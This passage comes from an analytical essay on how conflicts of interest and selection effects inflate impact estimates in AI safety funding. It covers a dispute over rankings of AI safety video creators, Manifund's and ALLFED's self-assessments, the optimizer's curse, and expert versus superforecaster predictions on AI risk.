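| Trazzi's minutes, the evaluators' revised cost | 4,150,000 | 26,000 | 160 | 0.1 | 16 |
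| The same, with Trazzi's weight | 4,150,000 | 26,000 | 160 | 1.0 | 160 |
| Trazzi's first calculation, with his later weight | 3,100,000 | 8,000 | 389 | 1.0 | 389 |

The $8,000 covered the four weeks since donors had begun to pay Trazzi, at $2,000 a week. Abramovitch counted all thirteen weeks since the first clip, because otherwise creators could raise their scores for a while by not paying themselves, and he said he had done the same for everyone. Trazzi told him to go ahead and use $26,000, which lowered Trazzi's score by a factor of 2.4, from 389 to 160.

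The minutes people watched are recorded, but Abramovitch estimated them. He had asked Trazzi for the minutes by direct message, received views instead, and multiplied those by the average length of a clip and the share he thought people watched. The result was about five seconds per view, while Trazzi's count implies nearly fifty. Using the average length underestimates the minutes when long clips get most of the views, and six of Trazzi's ten most successful clips ran for more than a minute. Trazzi said that the request came on the day of publication, when he was away from his laptop and couldn't add up the minutes, and that nobody followed up. He had also offered to help if the evaluators delayed publication, but they refused. Chen explained that the two evaluators had about a quarter of one person's working time for the project, and preferred to publish early and correct errors in public.

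The remaining input, the quality weight, is a matter of judgement. For the clips, Trazzi raised the audience weight from 2 to 3 and fidelity from 0.1 to 0.45. He put alignment at 0.75, where the evaluators' total implies about 0.5. All three changes favour him, and together they multiply the score by about ten, just as slightly favourable assumptions multiply in a self-estimate. His reasons were that more than half of his viewers lived in rich countries, 88% were over 25, and most of the viewing time went to the longer clips. Abramovitch thought that excerpts from other people's podcasts don't get a message across well.

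Trazzi first set the fidelity of his clips at 0.9. Neel Nanda objected that he could hardly imagine that figure for anything on TikTok, where most people scroll past half-engaged. After this single comment, Trazzi wrote that Nanda was right and halved the figure, which cut his result from 2.0 to 1.0. He had also noticed that Abramovitch gave Cognitive Revolution only 0.5, and he didn't want to rate his clips above it. Nanda was a third party but not a complete outsider, since he had paid for about a month of the clips, though that gave him more reason to think well of them.

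Nanda sided with Trazzi on the long videos. The evaluators had given The Inside View's YouTube channel a weight of 0.2, which Nanda called unreasonable and out of line with the other channels. Trazzi argued for 2.7. His second most watched video was an interview with Robert Miles, whose own channel had a weight sixty times as high as his, and Cognitive Revolution, weighted twelve times as high, had republished one of his episodes. He also reported that advertisers paid $14.80 per thousand views with ads, near the top of the American range according to the first website he found. Advertising rates are a useful check because neither side sets them. But 2.7 also includes a perfect 1 for alignment, which Trazzi justified by saying that he posts what he most wants to say. Any creator could give that reason, so the alignment weight can't be used to distinguish good messages from bad ones when creators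 score themselves.

The ninetyfold gap for the clips combines a factor of 8.9 from data and a factor of 10 from judgement. The difference in data comes mostly from an error by the evaluators. The difference in judgement doesn't show who was biased, because a creator with no stake and an evaluator with no grudge might still rate good clips at 1.0 and 0.1 respectively.

### Corrections that hurt the people who made them

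Other creators sent corrections that lowered their own scores. Abramovitch had guessed that people watched about 50% of each AI Species video. Spartz sent him the raw data and said 30–35% was more realistic, which would cut the channel's minutes by 30–40%. Abramovitch had also estimated from public grants that Rational Animations, which makes animated explainers, cost about $3.5 million. The channel told him it had spent $4.4 million, which lowers its score by a fifth. 80,000 Hours gave him a cost of $126,000 for the first AI in Context video, but three months later its retrospective put the total at about $160,000.

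Robert Miles, by contrast, calculated that the ranking understated his cost-effectiveness by a factor of 12.5 to 14.8. Part of the gap is a simple correction to his channel's watch time, which was 46.4 million minutes, 47% more than the evaluators' estimate of 31.6 million. The rest depends on his choices about costs and which videos to count. He replaced the $1 million cost with about $300,000, a figure that came from an AI research tool and was lower than he had expected. Chen replied that the $1 million was meant to include years of unpaid work. Miles also added 97 million minutes from videos he had made with Computerphile, a computer science channel, but left out whatever Computerphile had spent on them.

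Trazzi also found errors that favoured other channels. The evaluators had credited the Future of Life Institute's podcast with 17 million views, but that figure covered the institute's whole YouTube channel, including expensive short films about killer robots and nuclear war. The podcast had about 1 million. Trazzi stood to gain if a rival's score fell, but he was right about the error, and Abramovitch confirmed that he had used the whole channel.

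These examples make it hard to believe that creators simply inflate their numbers. But Spartz and Rational Animations reported facts that anyone with access to their accounts could check, while the big upward revisions depended on choices about weights and what to count. Creators also have a reason to complain in public only when their scores are too low, and Trazzi had more reason than anyone because his two entries almost certainly held the bottom two places in the original ranking. His case shows that two informed people using the same formula can disagree tenfold about quality, but it can't show how large the disagreement usually is.

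### The evaluators' own position

Neither evaluator was strictly independent. In Manifund's edition of *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, Chen introduced the ranking by saying that videos were among Manifund's most popular projects, that he wanted better estimates of the work it funded, and that it might run a fellowship for creators at Mox, a San Francisco workspace. Mox's *A fellowship for AI safety video creators* cites about 120 viewer-minutes per dollar and calls this "remarkable efficiency". People who plan such a fellowship benefit if video looks cost-effective. As one commenter noted, established channels are also a poor guide to what twenty new fellows would achieve, because the list leaves out channels that collapsed or never found an audience.

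Abramovitch gives grants through Manifund, including $5,000 for a documentary about AI risk. A month before he scored Trazzi's clips for the ranking, he publicly criticised Trazzi's request for money on the Manifund page *Grow an AI safety TikTok channel to reach tens of millions*. Trazzi wanted $2,000 a week, about $100,000 a year. Abramovitch took this as a sign that spending had got out of control, and felt confident that students or people in poorer countries could achieve four or five times as much for the money. In the same comment he said he was uncertain about the impact per dollar and was about to start a project to address that.

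Trazzi's supporters and critics could hardly ignore this history when they read the low score. Abramovitch replied that he and Chen had planned the ranking before the request appeared, and that he could prove it. He denied adjusting weights to push Trazzi down, and said his usual bias was against projects that spend freely. During the August exchange, he had apologised for singling Trazzi out and said he was somewhat open to paying him retroactively for an earlier documentary. He also observed that creators in general wanted a method that gave them better numbers. The cost rule supports him, since he applied it to everyone. The fidelity weight of 0.1 is harder to defend or attack, because it rests on his impression after weeks of watching these channels.

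Chen's ties gave him reason to lean the other way. He had given a small sum to the TikTok project and helped fund the documentary, and he said he might be biased. Spartz, whose channel competed with Trazzi's in the ranking, gave $2,000 to the clips and argued that making them took real skill. Trazzi had once given $20 to Doom Debates, another of the ten channels. With so many small, conflicting ties, it is hard to predict the direction of the bias from a list of interests.

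An informal poll probably influenced the ranking more than most of these ties. Abramovitch asked about 50 people which AI safety creators they watched or liked best. He messaged four acquaintances in the field and met the rest at Mox and at a social gathering called Taco Tuesday. Everyone named Robert Miles first, and three said they worked in AI safety because of his videos. Abramovitch therefore gave Miles's audience a weight of 12, three times that of Rational Animations.

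Trazzi objected that Miles had been nearly the only person making such videos for years, so people would naturally name him. He also questioned the inference from "good people watch Miles" to "people who watch Miles are good". Suppose one channel has a million viewers, 50 of them promising researchers, and another has 10,000 viewers, 40 of them promising researchers. The first would win a poll of promising researchers, but they make up a share of the second's audience that is 80 times as large. The formula already includes reach as minutes, so a weight based on fame counts it twice. Abramovitch conceded that his sample leaned towards San Francisco and AI safety. But he also pointed to the many viewers who came to Miles from Computerphile, whose audience is young and technical, and he thought that 12 was, if anything, too low.

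### Counting actions instead of minutes

Trazzi followed his comments with a separate critique. He accepted the three quality weights as useful, but noted that Abramovitch had said he really wanted to buy things like career changes, protests and letters to governments. Trazzi argued that the list had missed the best candidate by that standard. Siliconversations, a small channel, had made a video specifically to get viewers to email their political representatives. It led to more than 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views, or at least one email for every 40 views. A Rational Animations video made with the same campaign group, ControlAI, had 1.4 million views and, as Trazzi understood it, produced far fewer emails.

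He proposed replacing minutes with views and adding three factors: successful actions per view, how neglected that kind of content is, and how original it is. He also suggested comparing videos only with others that do the same job, since a short introduction and a technical podcast reach people at different stages. Successful actions, such as emails, are closer to a result than minutes are, though counting emails would miss someone who changes career three years later, as Trazzi acknowledged. Neglectedness and originality are also matters of judgement, which adds room for favourable choices.

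Parts of the proposal would help his own clips. Counting views would move them from the bottom of the list to the top. He also considered short videos neglected, and his was the only short-video account among the ten. The other changes would hurt him. His clips mostly repeat what someone else has said, so they would score lower on originality. He had told donors in August that he left out appeals to act because they make TikTok videos reach fewer people, so the clips would have scored close to zero on his own measure of successful actions per view.

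## Estimates by funders and by advocates of a cause

The video creators wanted grants, so they had an obvious reason to want high scores. Funders should be more skeptical, and they usually are before they make a grant. Afterwards, they also have a reason to want high scores, because they are evaluating their own decision.

### How a funder comes to like its grants

A funder picks the proposals that look best, and some of them look best only because the funder has overrated them. If its forecasting errors are about as large as the real differences between proposals, and both follow a bell curve, then on average half of a chosen proposal's apparent lead over the rest is error. Chosen grants therefore tend to do worse than forecast even if the funder is unbiased. The person who recommended a grant then has to decide whether to call it a success.

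That decision affects next year's budget if the funder raises money from donors. The funder also chooses which grants to write about, and that choice can distort its account even if every word is true.

Funders often ask grantees what difference a grant made. This is sensible, because grantees know how much money they had and who would have had to take another job without the grant. But grantees will probably apply again, which gives them a reason not to say they would have managed without the funder's money.

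### Manifund reviews six of its grants

In 2025 Manifund published *What makes a good "regrant"?*, Jesse Richardson's review of some grants made by its regrantors. Richardson, who had recently joined Manifund, described three grants he thought were great and three he thought were a poor fit for the programme. He called his views low-confidence hot takes. The post also invited donors to fund the next round of regranting, and Manifund asks large donors to add 5% for its running costs.

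| Project | Regrantors' money, $ | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timaeus, a new research group | 143,200 | praised | its first research funding |
| ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast | 37,000 | praised | other funders avoid work on China |
| *Shallow review of AI safety 2024* | 9,000 | praised | quick, and drew in other donors |
| Epoch AI, for a new benchmark | 200,000 | doubted | confidential, and might speed up AI progress |
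| AI Frontiers, an essay platform | 250,000 | doubted | the regrantor's own project |
| SaferAI, a French policy group | 100,000 | doubted | might be growing too fast |

Half of these six grants got praise, but the praised ones account for only a quarter of the money. Richardson didn't pick the six at random, so they are weak evidence about the whole programme. Still, a donor who weights the grants by size will get a worse impression than one who counts them.

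Timaeus studies how structure forms inside neural networks as they train. In late 2023 four regrantors paid its founders to find out whether this was a promising way to make AI safe. Richardson made a fairly modest claim about the effect of their money. He thought the group would probably have won its later funding anyway, including $500,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, but that Manifund had helped it start several months sooner. Jesse Hoogland, one of the founders, agreed that the team could start months earlier, and was also "pretty sure" that Manifund's public support had played a significant role in winning later grants.

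Hoogland is well placed to judge how many months the grant saved, since he knows what the team would have lived on without it. He is less reliable on whether it helped win the later grants, because only the people who made them know what persuaded them. The time saved also limits how much credit Manifund can take. If its money moved the start forward by four months, and the group goes on to do five years of work, crediting Manifund with all five years would overstate its effect fifteenfold.

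Even the months are less certain than they sound. Austin Chen, who added comments to the review, remembered a "game of chicken" among regrantors over projects such as Timaeus. Everyone thought these were obviously good, but it wasn't clear who should spend their budget on them. A project with several willing backers doesn't depend on any one of them, though it may still have depended on Manifund as a whole. (Waiting for someone else to pay also uses up time, which is what fast grants are meant to save.)

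Richardson's judgment of the research is less firm. He said he wasn't well placed to judge the approach's chances of success, but concluded that the grant had shown it to be worth pursuing. He cited papers by Timaeus and its collaborators and talks at three AI companies. These are good signs, but researchers seldom say that their own new field isn't worth pursuing.

ChinaTalk's email audience grew from 26,000 to 51,000 after the first regrant, and Richardson admired its early coverage of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. He also wished that an expanded regranting programme had let it grow sooner, so his account of its success was also an argument for a larger budget. ChinaTalk already had a good product on about $35,000 a year before the grant, and nobody knows how many of the new readers it would have gained without the grant.

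### What the review admits

The largest and most awkward of the six grants was $250,000 that Dan Hendrycks, a regrantor who runs the Center for AI Safety, directed from his budget to the Center's own platform for essays on AI safety. He also became the platform's editor-in-chief. Richardson liked the essays and thought the grant a reasonable use of money, but he objected that regranting exists to give donors access to an expert's judgement of other people's work. Donors who admired Hendrycks's own projects could have given to the Center directly.

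Hendrycks disputed the inclusion, and Manifund printed his objection. He said that the platform was only a couple of weeks old, and that his earlier grant for WMDP, a benchmark, had similar features and had had longer to prove itself. His objection is fair on whether the essays were doing any good, but Richardson was complaining about who had chosen the project and who had received the money, which was already clear on the first day.

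The disclosure should change how donors read this recommendation. Hendrycks would probably have liked the project whether it was excellent or just decent, so donors can't infer much about its quality from his support. This is no evidence that the project is bad. Donors can set his opinion aside and read the essays, or ask someone else.

Manifund could easily have left out much of the unfavourable detail in its review. Neel Nanda, who helped pay for the *Shallow review*, was less sure than Richardson that it had been a particularly good grant. The new edition got about half as many upvotes as its predecessor, and a promised glossy report for policy people never appeared. Chen noticed that the grants in doubt tended to be large, to go to established organisations, and to come from a single, very active regrantor. He also wrote that famous regrantors make it easier for Manifund to raise money,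 which is a good reason to ask how it chooses them.

A funder has no motive to invent faults in its grants, so these admissions deserve more weight than the praise. But they did Manifund little harm. Chen said the doubted grants weren't necessarily bad, only poor examples of what regranting does better than other ways of giving. He also pointed out that the 2025 programme would have more regrantors with smaller budgets, so the review's doubts about large grants fit what Manifund was asking donors to support.

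The 2026 follow-up, *Regranting in 2026*, estimates a return of roughly ten times on a grant to an organisation that had since raised about $20 million from investors. The organisation had received $2 million from other funders before Manifund's regrantors funded it, so the regrantors can't claim credit for all of its growth. Investors pay for expected profits, which may have little to do with how much safer the organisation makes AI, so the tenfold return isn't an impact estimate, though it could be mistaken for one.

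Manifund also had Claude rank its grants in retrospect, and included the model's top five picks and its eighth among the "top hits". Claude has the advantage of having no budget to defend, but it may repeat the optimism of funders and grantees if it reads mostly what they have written about themselves. A Manifund employee also decided which of its picks to use.

### What larger funders report

Coefficient Giving gives away far more money, but it too can end up relying on what a grantee reports about itself. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* repeats, with proper attribution, a figure from MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, that over 80% of its alumni now work full-time in AI safety and security. But MATS admits only 4–7% of applicants, and people able to win a place might well have entered the field without it. Comparing alumni with applicants who narrowly missed a place would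 help show the programme's effect, and with so low an admission rate there should be plenty of such applicants.

Coefficient Giving also says in its 2026 update on AI and biosecurity that it is deciding faster and supporting grantees as they raise their ambitions. These facts about its grantmaking matter to applicants, but they aren't evidence of results for donors, because they would be just as true if the money had achieved nothing.

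Small funders would struggle to review all their grants even if they wanted to. An edition of Manifund's funder bulletin lists 234 Manifund grants for 2025 and the equivalent of one full-time employee, who would need about a year to review them at one grant a day. The same edition lists 226 grants by Coefficient, which has 70 staff. It gives no count for Longview, so a donor who hears of a successful Longview grant can't tell from the bulletin whether it was one of ten or one of a hundred.

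Nuño Sempere, who was outside the Long-Term Future Fund, reviewed its 2018–2019 grants. He later counted two significant mistakes and half a dozen minor ones in his review, across 24 grants (Sempere 2021, *Shallow evaluations of longtermist organizations*).

### ALLFED's estimate of its own cause and of AI safety

An advocate for one cause can also produce estimates for a rival cause. David Denkenberger co-founded the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), which looks for ways to feed people if a nuclear war or a volcanic eruption blocks the sun. ALLFED promotes resilient foods, which need little or no sunlight, such as mushrooms or protein from bacteria that live on natural gas. *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2022) compares spending on these foods with spending on AI safety.

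For nuclear war, the food side of the model is roughly

benefit per dollar = (yearly chance of war × years the preparation lasts × share of humanity's long-term potential lost × share of that loss averted) ÷ cost

The average inputs in one version are 0.6% a year, 20 years, 42% and 30%, which multiply to about 1.5% of humanity's long-term potential, for roughly $80 million. The actual calculation draws 32,000 sets of values from a range for each input. It also includes smaller food shortages, and subtracts a little in case a backup food supply makes countries less careful about nuclear weapons.

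The AI side assumes that the field will have about 500 safety researchers by the time risky systems arrive, and that doubling the field's work would avert another 3% of the bad outcomes. It also assumes that a new researcher costs $6 million over a career and attracts others, so each recruit counts as 2.3 researchers. With these average values, $6 million would remove about 0.02% of the risk from AI.

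Both versions of the model rated resilient foods above AI safety. The version just described gave 98% confidence that the next dollar would do more good if spent on resilient foods, and 84% confidence for the hundred-millionth dollar.

Two of the inputs, 42% and 30%, came from a survey that ALLFED sent to 32 global catastrophe researchers. Eight replied, of whom four were affiliated with ALLFED, and two of the eight were authors of the paper. ALLFED also asked how much its work had already reduced the long-term harm of a full-scale nuclear war. The average answer was 4%, for work that had cost the equivalent of less than $1 million.

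Denkenberger and colleagues acknowledge that affiliates might overrate the foods, that the wording of the questions assumed some benefit, and that these biases would make resilient foods look more cost-effective. They kept the answers because eight people bring more perspectives than the authors alone, but they did not adjust the 98% and 84% figures for these biases. The model runs in seconds, so they could easily have recalculated the result without the four affiliates to show how much their answers mattered.

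The other version, which uses inputs from Anders Sandberg, a co-author, is a weaker check than it looks. Sandberg thought that a nuclear war would destroy 7% of humanity's potential, a sixth of the survey's figure. But he also assumed that preparation would cost half as much and last nearly four times as long, which together raise the result 7.5 times and more than cancel the difference. The authors say he hadn't seen the survey version's inputs, so the agreement on the total may well be a coincidence. Still, the two versions disagree widely on the inputs. For the smaller food shortages, the survey's figure for the long-term damage is more than 400 times Sandberg's.

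The authors also asked how many of the food inputs they would have to set to pessimistic values before AI safety came out ahead. It took three in the survey version and five in Sandberg's. They didn't run the same test on the AI inputs, because they had adapted that part from other people's earlier work. Readers therefore can't tell how wrong ALLFED would have to be about AI safety, the rival cause, for the result to change. For example, the main method for estimating AI risk assigns AI 26% of all existential risk on average. Raising that share to half would nearly double that part of the estimate.

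Other choices made food preparation look less valuable relative to AI safety. The model counted AI risk over 100 years but gave food preparation a much shorter useful life, and the survey version left out deliberate nuclear attacks. Two of the four authors had also published on AI safety.

### What outsiders made of it

Sempere reviewed an older version of the model in 2021. He disagreed strongly with several inputs, including the chance of cost overruns and the effect ALLFED's work would have if it were ever needed, and replaced them with his own.

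| Version | Confidence that food wins: next dollar | Hundred-millionth dollar |
|---|---|---|
| ALLFED's older model | 95% | 60% |
| Sandberg's inputs, older model | 100% | 80% |
| Sempere's inputs, 2021 | 50% | 15% |
| Published survey version, 2022 | 98% | 84% |
| Published Sandberg version, 2022 | 99% | 93% |

For the next dollar, Sempere's inputs lower the probability from ALLFED's 95% to 50%. He stood by the 50% but thought the 15% was too low. The gap made him distrust ALLFED's figure, yet he called an even chance "still pretty good" and the case for an organisation in this area relatively solid. He was still unsure whether ALLFED itself was competent and cost-effective. Some of his colleagues thought it wasn't, and he had asked about its budget and staff but got no answer.

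The paper came out eight months later, and most of its figures were higher than the ones he had criticised. Its structure and some inputs had also changed, so the increase doesn't show that anyone ignored him.

The Unjournal, which publishes open reviews of research, then asked three evaluators to assess *Long Term Cost-Effectiveness of Resilient Foods for Global Catastrophes*. They gave it overall ratings of 40, 80 and 65 out of 100. The harshest evaluator found it absurd on its face that about $86 million could avert roughly 40% of the impact of a full-scale nuclear war. The authors agreed that their cost estimate was probably too low and said they had since raised it. The evaluator also disliked the comparison with AI safety, because a mediocre case for resilient foods would look excellent beside a poor enough case for AI safety. The authors replied that they had chosen AI safety because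 many people consider AI the greatest existential risk, and that they wanted to attract more money to resilient foods, not take it away from AI safety.

In the same reply, they also gave an absolute estimate. Their median was that a billion dollars spent at this rate would lower existential risk by five percentage points, or $2 million per hundredth of a point. A researcher outside ALLFED later estimated about $260 million per hundredth of a point for a pilot project costing $10–100 million. That is 130 times as expensive, and ALLFED's figure is just outside the optimistic end of her 70% range of $2.2 million to $2.7 billion. The two projects aren't identical, and she had spent only 15 to 20 hours on her estimate, including revisions after comments from ALLFED. Her estimate still met her own organisation's threshold of $500 million per hundredth of a point.

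Both outsiders concluded that ALLFED was far too confident but that its cause was still worth considering. A reader who rejected the estimate because of who made it would have missed the second conclusion.

Caveats can also get lost when a paper is summarized. In its own summary of Denkenberger and colleagues, ALLFED gives the confidence as "at least 84%" and suggests that resilient foods should be a top priority. That figure assumes the model is correct. In the paper's abstract, Denkenberger and colleagues warn that uncertainty about the model and the underlying theory is very large and "significantly reduces our overall confidence".

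### Campaigners, researchers and trainers

Advocates can make an estimate that suits them without a long model. One series of posts on the Effective Altruism Forum estimated that American AI governance had three researchers for every advocate, and argued that the ratio should be reversed, on the grounds that good ideas already existed but almost nobody was turning them into legislation or campaigning for them. The author had built up an advocacy group and was frustrated that its funders had never said what results they expected for $2 million.

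He was open about that history, and readers should keep it in mind, but they can check the ratio themselves. The ratio depends on who counts as an advocate. Suppose a field has 90 researchers and 30 advocates, and 20 of the researchers also spend much of their week briefing officials. Counting those 20 as advocates lowers the ratio from 3 to 1.4. A ratio also can't show where the next dollar would do the most good, since a field might need three researchers to give one advocate something worth saying.

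The funders he criticised also have interests. He counted four academic-style thinkers for every political advocate on their AI safety teams, and suggested that these teams might favour work they understand and researchers they know. This is plausible, and a funder could use the same kind of argument against him. He proposed that funders write down their criteria, assign points to each, and explain any exceptions. Scoring wouldn't remove anyone's preferences, but it would at least let outsiders see them. He also sent a draft of the final post to the five largest institutional funders so that they could correct factual errors, which most critics don't do.

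An organiser of AI Safety Camp, a part-time online research programme, published a list of the projects they guessed were the most cost-effective in AI safety. The list included the camp, which was raising money at the time. The organiser disclosed the connection beside the entry and said at the top that the list was based on guesses, not calculations. Readers can correct for the conflict of interest by ignoring what the list says about the camp.

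The disclosure may not be enough, because it covered only one entry. The list favoured online work in which a small team serves many people, and the camp, with 133 participants and two organisers, does very well by that criterion. The camp and other entries might have done better or worse if the criterion had been the quality of the research produced or the number of people kept in the field. A commenter noticed that every suggestion was about bringing people into the field or supporting them there, and none was a research project. People who run training programmes tend to believe in training, and that belief could have shaped the whole list.

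## How belief decides who becomes an estimator

Most people who run training programmes believed in training before they started. Those who doubted it found other work, so they don't write impact estimates of training programmes. A field's estimates can therefore be far too high on average even if every estimator is honest and never picks a favourable number.

### A model of who joins

Suppose 1,000 people each form a view of how much good a dollar does in some field. None of them has a stake in the answer, and their views are noisy but unbiased on a log scale, so a guess ten times too high is as likely as one ten times too low. Only people whose view exceeds some threshold think the field is worth joining, and only those who join write about it.

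If the views follow a bell curve, the average view among the joiners is

average = μ + σ × φ(t) ÷ (1 − Φ(t))

Here μ is the average view of all 1,000 people, which in this model is the truth, and σ is the standard deviation of their views. The threshold lies t standard deviations above μ. The height of the standard bell curve at the threshold is φ(t), and 1 − Φ(t) is the share of people above it.

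If σ is one power of ten, about two-thirds of people are within a factor of ten of the truth. If the most optimistic half join, the fraction is 0.399 ÷ 0.5, or 0.80, so the joiners' average is too high by a factor of 10^0.80, or about 6. If only the most optimistic tenth join, the fraction is 0.1755 ÷ 0.1, or 1.755, and their average is too high by a factor of about 57.

| Assumptions | Top half join | Top tenth join |
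|---|---|---|
| Views vary by a factor of 10, and belief alone decides who joins | 6 times too high | 57 times |
| Views vary by a factor of about 3 | 2.5 times | 7.5 times |
| Views vary by a factor of 10, and other motives matter as much as belief | 3.7 times | 17 times |

The last row allows for people who join because of the salary, the interesting problems or their friends. Nobody has measured how much views on AI safety vary, or what share of the people who seriously considered the field joined it, so the table shows only that the bias could be large. The bias would usually enter an impact estimate through the value per unit. An organisation could count its students and costs correctly and still get a result six times too high because everyone there overrates a year of safety research sixfold.

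The most important assumption is that people's views differ because of noise, not because some know more. If the joiners had better information than everyone else, the average of all 1,000 views would be wrong and the joiners might be right. The model also assumes that joiners don't correct for their own selection. Someone who knew they were in the top tenth only by chance ought to move towards the average, but an error in one's own thinking usually feels like an insight others have missed.

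Funding can have the same effect as the threshold without changing anyone's mind. If funders pay people who share their views, those people have time to write, while people with other views go back to their day jobs.

### Why a hundred insiders are little better than ten

A cryptocurrency trader once pointed out that nearly all the startups entering his industry made sense only if bitcoin had a good chance of rising more than fivefold. If 100 clever people had unbiased but noisy views about bitcoin, a poll of all of them would give a decent answer, because their errors would mostly cancel. But the people who found startups and write about them are the believers, plus a few habitual critics with their own biases. Polling more founders doesn't help, because the people whose errors would offset theirs didn't believe in bitcoin enough to found a startup.

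Selection by belief also makes the remaining people agree more closely. In the model, views vary by a factor of only about 2.6 within the top tenth, compared with ten in the whole population. The average of 100 such insiders would typically fall within about 10% of the same wrong answer, 57 times the true value, so their agreement is not a sign of accuracy.

People who join a field then read the same papers and talk to the same colleagues, which gives them further errors in common. For errors with an average of zero and a correlation of r between any two people,

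typical error of the average = σ × √(r + (1 − r) ÷ n)

where n is the number of people. With independent errors, averaging 100 people removes 90% of the typical error. With a correlation of 0.5, it removes 29%, and averaging a million people removes hardly any more. The biased consultant's analysis of a medical device would do little harm beside four others whose authors were biased in unrelated ways. It would do a lot of harm if the other four authors also believed in the device before they started.

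### Picking the best-looking project

Insiders also choose between projects, and this can produce overestimates even if they value the field correctly. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that people who take unbiased estimates at face value and pick the option with the highest one should expect that option to be worth less than its estimate.

Smith and Winkler worked through a case with three options, each with an estimation error of one standard deviation. If all three are equally good, the winning estimate is too high by 0.85 standard deviations on average. The figures below for unequal options come from *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007), which they published after an outside consultant found a mistake in their simulation. The original paper had understated the disappointment, giving 0.22 instead of 0.54.

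| Gap between neighbouring options' true values (standard deviations) | Expected disappointment (standard deviations) | The same, if one standard deviation is a factor of ten | Chance of picking the best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 7.1 times too high | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 3.5 times | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 1.6 times | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 1.2 times | 98% |

The overestimate grows with the number of options. The best-looking of 30 equally good projects will seem about two standard deviations better than it is, or roughly a hundredfold if one standard deviation of error is tenfold. The overestimates from the two kinds of selection also multiply. Someone who overrates the whole field sixfold, and then picks the best-looking of three projects whose true values lie one standard deviation apart, will overrate that project about 22-fold.

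A commenter on *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, recalled a similar problem with bids for contracts. The lowest bidder has very likely underestimated the cost and will probably lose money. Something like this can also happen when several funders consider the same project. If five funders judge it independently, with errors of a factor of ten, the most enthusiastic will overrate it about 15-fold on average, and that funder's support alone may be enough for the project to go ahead.

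Smith and Winkler propose Bayesian adjustment, which pulls each estimate towards the value of a typical option, and pulls harder when the estimate is less reliable. Suppose the true values of projects vary by a factor of ten. A speculative project looks 100 times as good as a typical one, but its estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten too, so the adjustment cuts it to 10 times. A less speculative project looks 30 times as good, and its estimate is probably right to within a factor of two, so the adjustment cuts it only to about 23 times, which makes it the better bet. But the calculation needs a value for the typical project, and if insiders supply it, the results will again be biased by who joined the field.

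### What specialists and forecasters predicted

The best data on how beliefs differ come from a tournament on threats to humanity that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. From June to October, 169 people made predictions and argued about them in teams. Some were experts in relevant areas, and the others were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate short-range predictions, mainly about politics and economics. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the Institute, reports that the median AI expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. For an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity, the figures were 12% and 2.1%.

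The gap is about as large as the model's factor of 6, but only by coincidence, because the model's spread was an illustration. Who took part is better evidence of selection. An AI researcher who thought the topic silly was unlikely to spend months on it. According to a comment under *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023), the Institute's report found that about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Another commenter noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and suspected that the experts who took part were unusually open to unorthodox ideas.

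The Institute later set up a structured debate, which Open Philanthropy paid for. Open Philanthropy staff were among those who referred the worried participants, according to *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*.

Superforecasters are also a selected group. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) cites evidence that their accuracy persists over several years, but that evidence comes from geopolitical forecasting. Most of the dramatic political events people can imagine don't happen within a year or two. A contest that asks about such events may favour people who bet against dramatic change, and those people could be slow to recognise it when it happens.

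In 2025 the Institute scored the 38 of its 172 questions whose answers had become known. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. Three of the four results on AI progress were scores on tests of language models, and the fourth was a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025.

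| Outcome | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, a mathematics test | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts gave the actual outcomes about two and a half times the probability that superforecasters did, though they were still too cautious. These results suggest that specialists' views about AI are not just enthusiasm.

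On climate technology, the superforecasters were closer than the experts. The median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster expected $4.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. For carbon dioxide captured from the air, the experts expected 0.60 million tonnes a year and the superforecasters 0.32 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million. The experts expected more than the superforecasters from both AI and climate technology, which made them less wrong about AI and more wrong about climate. This pattern would fit a general optimism about technology among the experts, though six questions can't establish one. Over all the scored questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

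The Institute surveys its newer panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public repeatedly over three years. *Introducing LEAP* (2025) reports that the experts expected AI to have major effects on society by 2040 but disagreed widely about how fast these would come. A later round, described in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* (2026), covered how AI will affect AI research. Another, described in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), repeated the question about 2040. Comparing answers over time can show whether one group moves towards the other as evidence comes in, but even full agreement about the pace of AI progress would not settle how dangerous AI is.

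### A high risk doesn't make a project good

A project's benefit depends on the size of the risk multiplied by the share of it the project removes. Suppose one person puts the risk of extinction from AI at 3% and thinks a project would remove a ten-thousandth of it. Another puts the risk at 0.38% but thinks the project would remove a thousandth. The second person is much less worried but values the project slightly more, because by their estimates it removes 0.00038 percentage points of risk, compared with 0.0003 by the first person's.

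The tournament showed that the size of the risk can do little to settle how resources should be divided. Both experts and superforecasters gave AI the largest share when asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, between different threats. In the final survey, the superforecasters put nuclear weapons first only when they had to allocate $50 billion in a world where nobody was yet spending anything. Hadshar and the Institute suggest that forecasters thought AI was underfunded at the time. They also note that if the risk is completely intractable, its size doesn't matter.

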